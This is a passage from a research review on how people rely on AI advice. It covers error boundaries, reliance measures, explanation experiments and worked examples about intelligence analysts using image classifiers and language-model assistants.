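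| Structured interview | Answers questions such as when the classifier might be wrong | Results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill |
| Diagram | Draws the classifier's parts and how they affect each other | Drawing can take a long time |

These methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew adequate diagrams did not do better on a prediction task, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one method and caution against assuming that good performance shows a good mental model.

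The prediction task best fits the question of reliance because it directly tests an analyst's knowledge of the error boundary. It works only if the images include the difficult cases. Without images containing snow, an analyst who thinks the classifier never fails would still get a perfect score.

### Two measures of reliance

Once researchers know what a user believes, they still have to measure what she does with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues ask people to make a judgment, show them the AI system's advice, and let them revise. They then calculate two proportions:

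- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the user switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the user holds firm.

Suppose an analyst and an assistant answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60, only the assistant is right on 20, only the analyst is right on 10, and both give the same wrong answer on the other 10. Alone, the assistant gets 80 right and the analyst 70. The table compares the analyst's results when she sees the assistant's advice without an explanation, with an explanation that is merely persuasive, and with one that helps her tell right advice from wrong.

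| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right | Right first judgments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10/20 = 50% | 7/10 = 70% | 60 + 10 + 7 = 77 | 3 |
| Merely persuasive | 16/20 = 80% | 2/10 = 20% | 60 + 16 + 2 = 78 | 8 |
| Aids discrimination | 16/20 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% | 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 | 2 |

The persuasive explanation led the analyst to correct six more of her mistakes but also to abandon five more of her right answers, for a net gain of one. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see the slight improvement and miss the two larger effects behind it. The analyst got 78 answers right, fewer than the 80 she would have got by copying the assistant every time. Only the explanation that aids discrimination produced complementary performance, with 84 right answers.

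Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate whenever it produces this kind of gain, which is a looser test than following all right advice and no wrong advice. In the example, if *a* is relative AI reliance and *s* is relative self-reliance, she gets 60 + 20*a* + 10*s* answers right. To beat the assistant's 80, *s* must be greater than 2 − 2*a*. If *a* is 80 percent, she has to keep her own answer in more than 40 percent of the cases where she was right and the assistant was wrong. If *a* is 50 percent, she can't beat the assistant even if she keeps her answer in all of those cases, so underreliance can also prevent a gain. If she always distinguished right advice from wrong, she would get 90 answers right.

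Both measures leave out the 70 cases in which she and the assistant agree, because nobody can tell from her final answer whose judgment she relied on. A cruder measure would count how often she accepts wrong advice. Without an explanation she accepts it 13 times out of 20, but in 10 of those cases she had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between an assistant that leads someone to abandon a right answer and one that only makes the same mistake she did. But in intelligence work, if the assistant's agreement makes an analyst more confident in a wrong judgment, her report may state high analytic confidence, and neither measure would capture that harm.

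The measures also require a known correct answer and an initial judgment to compare with the final one, but an analyst who starts from an assistant's draft has no initial judgment.

### Why trust questionnaires cannot settle the matter

Asking users whether they trust the system would be much easier, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that the answers do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. In the worked example, the analyst and the assistant agree 70 times, and both are wrong in 10 of those cases. If she learns the correct answers late or never, those 10 cases will look to her like further evidence that the assistant is reliable.

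A questionnaire also can't separate the two explanations in the example. With either one, the analyst accepts 76 of the assistant's 80 right answers, so she might reasonably rate the assistant highly in both cases. The explanations differ in how often she accepts its wrong answers. Counting how often she switches to the assistant's answer is no better. She switches 13 times without an explanation, 24 times with the persuasive one and 18 times with the one that aids discrimination, so a developer who wanted as many switches as possible would choose the persuasive explanation.

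Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Of the 22 studies, 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and another 10 used the simpler count of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected. The remaining two measured whether the technology helped or harmed the final decision. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Raees and Papangelis add that most of this work concerns classification with a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. For example, an assistant's four-page draft might have a sound main judgment but include two bad citations and omit an alternative. An analyst who keeps half of that draft has neither switched to the assistant's answer nor kept their own.

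### Checking the answer

An explanation can persuade users without helping them discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the user verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, the user must trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Some problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution takes very long to find but is quick to check.

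Most explanations do not allow this. Fok and Weld describe a system that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and, as its explanation, highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a user who reads only the highlights will miss this. A system can also give a right answer for a bad reason. The user may then reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

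Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, counting each task separately. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and three showed it when people saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score but no explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the published results themselves, which is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

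The theory implies that explanations should help intelligence analysts more with retrieval, where they can open the cited report, than with forecasting. But Fok and Weld's example, in which a highlighted passage settles where Albert Einstein was born, assumes a trusted source. An analyst who follows a link to Curveball's testimony can verify that he described mobile weapons plants, but not that they existed. An explanation can also verify one answer without being able to verify the opposite. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a summary's links can't reveal a report that the search missed.

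Analysts usually can't verify a forecast when they have to decide, and chance affects whether it turns out to be right. Fok and Weld therefore object to grading reliance by outcomes. If two loan applications are identical and only one borrower defaults, the same advice is right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart in advance. They would instead judge reliance by whether the user followed her own judgment or the AI system's according to which was more likely to be right. A reviewer could apply this standard the day a forecast appears, but would need a record of how accurate the analyst and the system have been on similar questions, which intelligence agencies often lack.

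### When users bother to check

An analyst may not check an AI assistant's answer even when the explanation would let her verify it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the effort of doing a task themselves, or of checking the system's answer, against the benefit of getting it right. For example, few people send an automatically generated reply to an important email from their boss without reading the reply first, because a mistake would be embarrassing and reading takes seconds.

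This could explain why many experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. If people have to answer a question about a passage, reading the system's reasons takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saves them no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations will reduce overreliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and their own maze experiments support this.

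An example with invented numbers shows how an analyst might decide whether to check a sentence in a summary. Suppose she thinks the sentence has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, that checking would catch three-quarters of such mistakes, and that avoiding a mistake is worth 40 minutes of her time. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 × 40 = 6 minutes. She will open a linked passage if it takes two minutes, but she won't spend two hours searching the original reports again.

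An explanation can make checking easier but also less likely. A link to the passage shortens the check, but if the explanation sounds convincing, it may also lower her estimate of the chance of a mistake. If that estimate falls to 5 percent, checking is worth only 1.5 minutes, and she won't open even the link. The 40 minutes is also only her own loss from a mistake. If nobody will discover the mistake for years, she may put that loss much lower than the harm to the people who act on the report.

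### Does the user need to know the mechanism?

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, doubt that users need a mental model of the system at all. People routinely trust machines whose workings they don't know. A commuter, for example, relies on her car without knowing what technical conditions would keep the engine from starting. Dorsch and Moll think that theories based on mental models in effect require users to acquire a developer's expertise. They also reject a version based on error boundaries, which they take from Bansal and colleagues (2019). They think it can't explain why stated confidence or examples of similar cases have worked well in some experiments.

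Dorsch and Moll would instead have AI systems give users reasons, counterfactuals and confidence levels. Suppose a hiker who knows the terrain disagrees at a crossroads with a partner who knows only the navigation equipment. Before changing her mind, she will want to know why he prefers the other path, how his answer would change if the facts were different, and how sure he is. Similarly, an AI system could report 90 percent confidence in a recommendation and add that its confidence would fall to 40 percent if a certain fact were false.

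They are right that an analyst usually needs reasons for the conclusion more than an account of the software, and their counterfactuals resemble the indicators that ODNI wants in analytic products. Their argument about the car is weaker, because knowing *when* a machine fails is different from knowing *how* it works. Fok and Weld point out that experienced photographers often override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it can fail there. Drivers also know that brakes work less well on ice. The car comparison also overlooks that it's obvious when a car won't start, whereas an analyst can't tell that a count of bombers is wrong just by looking at the number.

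Analysts still need this knowledge when a system states its confidence, because the stated confidence may be badly calibrated. Dorsch and Moll accept that knowing when a system is overconfident is an important kind of error boundary, and they limit their proposal to systems with reliable confidence scores. They also compare theories mainly by how well they explain *perceived* trustworthiness. By that standard, the merely persuasive explanation in the worked example could count as a success, even though the analyst lost eight right answers because of it.

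Knowing the mechanism does become useful when conditions differ from those in which the system was tested. Suppose testers found that the classifier fails in snow, but nobody tried it on a salt flat. An analyst who knows only about the snow may trust the count, while one who knows that the classifier looks for dark shapes and loses them against glare will suspect the same problem on the salt flat. This matters more in intelligence than in most fields, because an adversary who learns which conditions the testers left out has a reason to move his aircraft to places with those conditions.

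## Experiments on mental models of AI systems

In 2012 and 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied how people learn a system's reasoning and how that knowledge affects their attempts to personalise it. Their 2013 experiment varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. An explanation is sound if it describes the system accurately, and complete if it covers the whole system. For example, "The classifier looks for dark shapes" could be sound but incomplete if the classifier also uses the length of shadows.

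*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants understood explanations of a music recommender's features, the facts about songs that it took into account, better than explanations of its process. They also understood the features better as the explanations became more complete. People with more complete mental models worked with the recommender more effectively, but this is weak evidence that the mental models made the difference, because a listener who cares a lot about music may spend longer both studying the recommender and correcting it. Listeners also know within seconds whether they like a song, and intelligence analysts rarely get feedback that fast.

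Kulesza and colleagues later recommended that explanations be iterative, sound and complete, but not overwhelming. An experiment with a computer game showed that it is hard to give complete explanations without overwhelming people.

### Explaining a game-playing agent

Anderson and colleagues built a game in which an AI agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which of the objects around it to attack. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damaging its own side. The 124 participants, students at Oregon State University with no training in AI, worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time, they predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing what it did. One group got no explanation. A second saw heat maps of the objects that most influenced the agent's estimates, a third saw bars showing the agent's estimates of the points of each type it would get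 from each possible attack, and a fourth saw both.

At the end, participants described the agent's method, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four facts, such as that the agent prefers to attack enemies. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. The bars seem to have contributed more than the maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant.

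The predictions were much less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with no explanation were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both combined several factors from the displays and picked the wrong target. No group showed signs of improving with practice. The full display could contain 24 bars with five heat maps for each, and some participants complained that they couldn't work out what mattered.

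The bars also seem to have distracted people from the game. Participants who saw only the bars mentioned the current state of the game less often when justifying their predictions, and many tried to predict what the agent's next explanation would look like. An analyst could make the same mistake with the airfield classifier by studying the heat map instead of the photograph under it.

One result bears directly on error boundaries because it concerns a fault in the agent. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random and had learned to predict penalties for this. It kept predicting them after the random moves stopped, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants showed that they understood this. All eight had seen the bars, so the bars did contain the clue, but most participants who saw them missed it.

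The game was simple, with four possible actions, and participants had limited time. People who saw both explanations also got more detailed heat maps than people who saw only heat maps, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Participants also never had to decide whether to follow the agent, which is a more serious limitation for the question of reliance. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a person can give a better account of a system without becoming reliably better at predicting it.

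### Simple boundaries and sudden updates

Some systems are easier to predict than others, whatever explanations come with them. According to Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues found that people worked most easily with systems whose error boundaries were parsimonious (simple to define) and non-stochastic (the system fails consistently).

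An analyst using the airfield classifier would need many more mornings to learn that "it miscounts in snow when the sun is low and there are more than ten aircraft" than to learn that "it miscounts in snow." Consistency also affects how fast she learns. If the classifier fails every time it snows, she will find the problem the first time she checks a count in snow. If it fails at random on half the snowy mornings, there is a one-in-eight chance that the first three counts she checks on those mornings are all correct, and she may decide that snow is harmless.

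The erratic classifier is more accurate than the consistent one. Over 100 mornings, 20 of them snowy, it gets about 90 counts right, while the consistent one gets 80. But suppose the analyst can count the aircraft by hand and is right nine times in ten. With the consistent classifier, she learns to recount in snow and ends up with 98 correct counts, 80 from the classifier and 18 of her own. With the erratic one, if she never learns to recount, she passes on about 90 correct counts. An agency that chose between the classifiers on accuracy alone would probably end up with fewer correct counts.

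The other 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues examines how updating a system can violate the expectations that users formed with the old version, causing failures that neither users nor developers foresaw. It describes a trade-off between performance and compatibility with those expectations. The table illustrates this trade-off with two invented updates to the consistent classifier. The "compatible" update fixes half the errors in snow and changes nothing else. The "incompatible" update fixes all the errors in snow but introduces ten new ones, on the ten mornings when the ground is bare and shadows are long.

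| Version | Classifier alone | With an analyst who recounts only in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 + 18 = 98 |
| Compatible update | 80 + 10 = 90 | 80 + 18 = 98 |
| Incompatible update | 70 + 20 = 90 | 70 + 18 = 88 |

Both updates raise the classifier's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. With the incompatible one, the analyst gets ten fewer mornings right and would do better to stop checking altogether. This happens because she recounts on the mornings when the classifier has become perfect and trusts it on the mornings when it now fails, not because she lacks skill or diligence. If somebody told her about the long shadows, she could recount on those ten mornings instead and get 70 + 9 + 20 = 99 right, more than she did with the original classifier.

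What users learn about an assistant's errors can quickly go out of date if it is built on a language model, because suppliers replace the models every few months. Suppose an analyst has learned that her assistant often gets page numbers wrong but quotes accurately. Its successor gets the page numbers right but makes small changes to quotations. She keeps checking page numbers, finds no mistakes, and concludes that the assistant has improved. ODNI requires agencies to check their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, but average performance can rise while new errors appear where users have stopped checking. To catch this, testers would have to run the old and new models on the same cases and list the ones that only the old model got right.

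Developers cannot avoid the problem by fixing every error. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners described fixing one fault in a model and then finding new, unrelated failures. Others delayed updates because they feared this would happen.

### Telling users where the system fails

If users struggle to infer the error boundary from explanations, developers can try telling them where it is. Cabrera and colleagues call such statements behaviour descriptions, and tested them with 225 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant labelled 30 items in one of three tasks, either alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and descriptions of where the AI performed poorly.

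The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers decide where it would fail. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another. The researchers told participants who received AI advice that the AI was 90 percent accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items they saw (73 percent). When an item belonged to a weak group, participants in the description condition also saw a sentence that either gave the AI's accuracy on items of that kind or named the two categories it tended to confuse.

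| Task | Weak groups | Gain over people working alone, with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 percentage points |
| Sorting satellite images into ten types | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying ten species of bird | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 percentage points |

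The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. People and AI achieved complementary performance only in the bird task. In the satellite task, people were right about 90 percent of the time on their own and could correct the AI without any help. In the most important comparison, people who had AI advice with descriptions and people who had it without them did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in any of the tasks. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

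Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions worked in two ways. One, as intended, was by helping people spot the AI's failures, though this effect shows clearly only with the woodpeckers. People who received the AI's advice without a description did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone, because they believed its wrong answers. People whom the description had warned did significantly better than those who received only the advice.

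With the hotel reviews, the warnings did not help on the weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. Yet a review is either real or fake, so someone told that the AI is right 20 percent of the time on a kind of review can reverse its answer and be right 80 percent of the time. Reversing it on both weak groups and following it elsewhere would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right answers out of 30, but participants averaged fewer than the 22 the AI got alone. People evidently need to be told both that a failure is likely and what to do about it, so "Recount by hand when there is snow" is a better warning than "40 percent accurate in snow."

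The other way, which surprised the researchers, was that people who saw the descriptions tended to follow the AI more often on *ordinary* items, where it was nearly always right. This is plausible, because an analyst who has seen a few bad counts and doesn't know the cause may start to doubt all of them, while one who knows that snow causes the errors can more easily accept the rest. But the evidence is thin. On ordinary hotel reviews, AI advice improved accuracy by 3 to 24 points without descriptions and by 10 to 31 points with them, and ranges that overlap so much are compatible with no difference. Still, the tendency appeared in all three tasks, which is some reason to take it seriously.

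The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. This was true even in the bird task, where the descriptions had helped people avoid some of the AI's mistakes.

It is debatable how much the descriptions changed participants' mental models, since the warning appeared beside each affected item and participants did not have to remember or recognise the weak groups. Some learning did take place, as an exploratory analysis found that accuracy on the hotel reviews with descriptions rose by about 0.6 points per item, or roughly 18 points from the first item to the last. In practice, software can show a warning beside the right cases only if it can tell which group each case belongs to. This is easy for short reviews and feasible for snow, but no program can reliably tell which reports come from informants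 who are lying.

### Overall accuracy and users' opinion of themselves

A single accuracy figure for the whole system is a warning that takes much less work to produce. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people use this figure poorly because they don't understand it. In the main experiment, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's advice. Some saw only the advice, some also learned that the system was 75 percent accurate, and some got an analogy as well, such as that the system was about as reliable as five-day weather forecasts or French train schedules.

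Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people relied on the system. Participants who saw the analogies got fewer decisions right (48 percent) than those who saw the figure alone (55 percent) or neither (54 percent). The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so all three groups would have done much better by copying it.

Participants' prior knowledge and beliefs affected how they interpreted the analogies. One participant had no idea how punctual French trains were, and another distrusted the system because they thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. People who knew the subject of their analogy found it more useful and felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on the system more appropriately. In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn, and which one they were looking at made no difference. The follow-up had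 no condition without an analogy, so it shows only that these analogies were about equally good or bad.

An accuracy figure of 75 percent is the same for every case, so it can't help a user tell right advice from wrong. It can help her judge whether the system is better than she is on average, but only if she knows her own accuracy. He et al. suspect that their participants overrated their own skill at judging loans, but did not measure this.

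He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measured people's opinion of their own performance. They gave 249 participants multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, with advice from an AI system that was right on four of every six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly with the system's help. Those who overestimated had switched to the system's answer in 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent for those who estimated correctly. The overestimators were also right much less often.

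Rejecting good advice may have made participants appear overconfident, rather than overconfidence causing them to reject it. They estimated how many of their final answers were correct. Someone who rejects good advice for any reason gets fewer answers right, so an ordinary guess of "four out of six" then counts as an overestimate.

Half the participants then completed a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated their own performance more accurately. The tutorial's effect on their decisions depended on whether they had initially overestimated or underestimated their performance.

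| | Overrated themselves: before → after | Underrated themselves: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

None of the gains among the overraters met the study's corrected threshold for significance, though the gains on the two reliance measures came fairly close. All the losses among the underraters met it. He et al. suggest that the tutorial showed underraters how good they were and gave them an illusion of superiority over the AI.

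Regression to the mean could also explain the changes in the table. Suppose everyone has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly and guesses that they got four of six right. Those who happen to get five or six right will count as underraters, with an average score of 87 percent. Those who get three or fewer will count as overraters, with an average of 42 percent. On the next six questions, both groups will average 60 percent even if the tutorial has no effect. The changes in the table have the same pattern.

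These figures come from comparing each group only with its own earlier results. A better test would compare underraters who took the tutorial with underraters who didn't. Across all participants, He and colleagues found no significant effect of the tutorial on the second batch. Anyone training analysts should therefore check whether a tutorial harms underraters, but that harm is not yet established, and the benefit to overraters is even less certain.

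### From fixed errors to changing assistants

All these experiments used systems whose error patterns did not change during a session, on tasks where the researchers knew the answers. Some intelligence work meets both conditions. For example, a detector that counts aircraft has a stable error boundary until its next update, and testers can find that boundary by comparing the detector's counts with human-labelled images. Telling analysts about the boundary seems well worth doing, although the participants in these experiments were crowd workers and students, not experts. An experienced imagery analyst may notice failures without help, as people did with the satellite images.

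Language-model assistants are harder to describe because their errors can depend on how the analyst words a request, and because "summarise this report" covers a far wider range of cases than "count the bombers". Some research on what people believe about these models is also of little use to an analyst deciding which citation to check. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), for instance, deals with the mental capacities people attribute to the models.

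For tasks with checkable answers, agencies could still write useful descriptions, such as "often misses reports that use a ship's former name" or "tends to drop caveats about the source when summarising more than ten documents". Writing these takes a lot of testing. Suppose an assistant drops a caveat in 20 percent of one kind of summary. A tester who checks five of them has a 0.8⁵ = 33 percent chance of seeing no mistake, and needs to check about 20 to reduce that chance to 1 percent. For 30 kinds of request, testers would have to check 600 summaries, and repeat the work when the supplier replaces the model.

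The reliability of an assistant's forecasts is even harder to test. Testers can try the assistant on past questions, but its training data may already contain the answers. If they wait two years for new questions to resolve, they will learn where the assistant's forecasts were unreliable, but by then analysts will almost certainly be using a different model.

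## Experiments on explained recommendations

In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases with advice from an AI system, and some participants also see an explanation for each recommendation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can check whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad or only make them agree with the system more often.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people and AI achieve complementary performance, meaning that the pair does better than either alone. According to the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), the explanations led participants to accept the AI's suggestions but did not necessarily produce complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues argued that explanations increase trust, so people accept suggestions whether or not they are correct. The survey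 also describes an experiment in which people predicted reoffending and income. Seeing the AI's predictions made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further.

Schemmer and colleagues, whose two measures of reliance separate gains from losses, got a more encouraging result in an experiment with 200 participants. People who saw which features had influenced the advice corrected more of their own mistakes by switching to right advice than people who didn't. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. The experiment could easily have missed a harmful effect here, because the second measure uses only the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, and there are usually few of these.

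Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested explanations that used feature weights, similar examples, or both in a study of 274 people. None of these improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the system's predictions easier to interpret. This result fits poorly with the theory that explanations improve decisions by improving understanding.

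### Judging the price of a used car

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show how accuracy can rise while discrimination stays the same. They recruited 240 non-professionals in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 online listings was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand.

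The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each listing, the researchers asked it for three separate verdicts: one based on the photographs, one on specifications such as mileage and age, and one on everything together. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. In each of these two groups, half the participants saw a short written explanation with every verdict they were shown.

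The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right on exactly 75 percent of them. It was right equally often whether the partial verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

Their main measure, which they call appropriate reliance, is the share of final decisions that were right. It rose from 61.8 percent with the plain verdict to 66.9 percent with the fullest display. The table, calculated from their results, also shows how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

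| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Overall and partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

People who were good at telling right advice from wrong would follow far more of the right advice than the wrong. Participants followed more of both with the fullest display than with the plainest, so the difference barely changed.

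Accuracy still rose because three-quarters of the advice was right. If participants follow a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, their accuracy is 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *b*). *a* was 9.6 points higher with the fullest display than with the plainest, and *b* was 8.4 points higher. The increase in *a* raised accuracy by 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points and the increase in *b* lowered it by 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1, for a net gain of 5.1 points.

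If the AI had been right on only 40 percent of the listings and the display had changed people's behaviour in the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 1.2 points (0.40 × 9.6 − 0.60 × 8.4 = −1.2). The airfield classifier, which miscounts whenever there is snow, would be right only 40 percent of the time in a month when snow lay on 60 percent of mornings. An agency could therefore find that an explanation improved accuracy in a summer test but reduced it in January. In the actual experiment, a participant who copied the AI every time would have scored 75 percent, well above every group's average.

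The separate effects of the two additions are less certain than the overall pattern. Written explanations raised accuracy, but the increase was barely significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had planned. With explanations, people followed right advice about 75 percent of the time, up from 70, and rejected wrong advice 38 percent of the time, down from 40, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations made people slightly better at telling the two apart.

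The partial verdicts did not significantly raise accuracy. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent but, more worryingly, cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement.

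Both partial verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. Treating them as independent evidence is like counting three reports from one informant as three sources. An analyst could easily make this error with a tool that runs one model over the imagery and again over the written reports, then presents both results as support for the conclusion.

The experiment may understate how much a good display of disagreement could help. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and users who learn the outcomes could discover this, but the participants received no feedback. The researchers also kept the overall explanations from mentioning any conflict between the photographs and the specifications, so no participant read why the two conflicted. The results on wrong advice also call for caution because they come from a pool of only 16 cars.

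### What people use to overrule a system

To reject bad advice, a person needs some reason to think it is bad. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud as they worked on two prediction tasks, one with tables of data and one with text. They found three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI. The airfield analyst could use any of them:

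- **The answer.** She can see four bombers in the image, and the classifier has counted twelve.
- **The features.** The heat map highlights snowdrifts, which she knows are irrelevant to the count.
- **The system's limits.** She believes that the classifier does badly on unusual images, and this one is unusual.

Chen and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work that separates how a model decides from how the case should be decided. Feature weights give information about how the model decides, and the user has to supply the knowledge of how the case should be decided.

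In one experiment, feature weights did not improve people's decisions and increased overreliance. Showing people two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer, reduced overreliance and helped people and AI achieve complementary performance. Such examples can reveal part of the AI's error boundary. For example, if the two past images most like a new one both show snow, and the classifier miscounted the objects in both, the analyst has good reason to count for herself.

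This conflicts with Casolin and colleagues' finding that people relied more on wrong advice when they saw examples. Their experiment had ten times as many participants, so it better measures the average effect of examples. Chen and colleagues' participants were also unusual, since 42 percent considered themselves experts in machine learning, and having to think aloud may have made them pay closer attention. Chen's experiment is more useful for understanding how attentive people reason. Casolin and colleagues add that Chen's participants often said feature weights were easier to use, although they were more accurate with examples. A developer who asked users which display they preferred might therefore choose the one they were less accurate with.

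Intuition can also lead people to overrule good advice. An analyst who was intuitively convinced in 2002 that Iraq had mobile weapons plants would probably have dismissed a system that correctly rated that claim as doubtful.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

An AI system can give the right answer and a wrong explanation for it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested how this affects people who are new to a task. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied the advice and explanations, and the researchers made sure all the advice was right. The wrong explanations cited features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style.

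After 12 buildings with or without help, participants classified six more on their own and then described each style in words.

| Help on the 12 buildings | Accuracy with that help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

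People given wrong explanations did significantly worse during the task than people given correct ones, so some of them rejected correct advice because the reasons for it were bad. They also described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen the advice without explanations. The experiment did not support the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task by themselves. The drop from 72.5 to 63.3 percent was not statistically significant, and people who had seen wrong explanations still did better alone than people who had received no help.

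Because the advice was always right, anything that made participants more willing to agree would have raised their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether correct explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. It does identify a harm that accuracy scores would not reveal. If an assistant correctly identifies a missile launcher but says it recognised the vehicle by its canvas cover, an analyst who accepts this will make the right judgment but give the wrong reason in her report, and she may look for canvas covers next time.

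*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of correct and incorrect AI advice with correct and incorrect explanations. The 136 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI system that was right half the time. The system gave its explanations either in words or by showing the three photographs it rated most similar. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI named, even when that species was wrong.

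Some of the experts' errors came from explanations that were correct in this sense, because photographs that fit the wrong advice made it more convincing. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 57 percent of the time if the three photographs didn't fit the advice, but only 29 percent if they did. When the advice was right, photographs that didn't fit it made both experts and non-experts less likely to accept it. Written explanations had weaker effects, perhaps because people notice a mismatched photograph more easily than a wrong detail in a sentence.

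This is a problem for any reviewer who checks whether an assistant's reasons fit its conclusion. That check is a fair test of the explanation's coherence, but a wrong conclusion with well-matched evidence would also pass.

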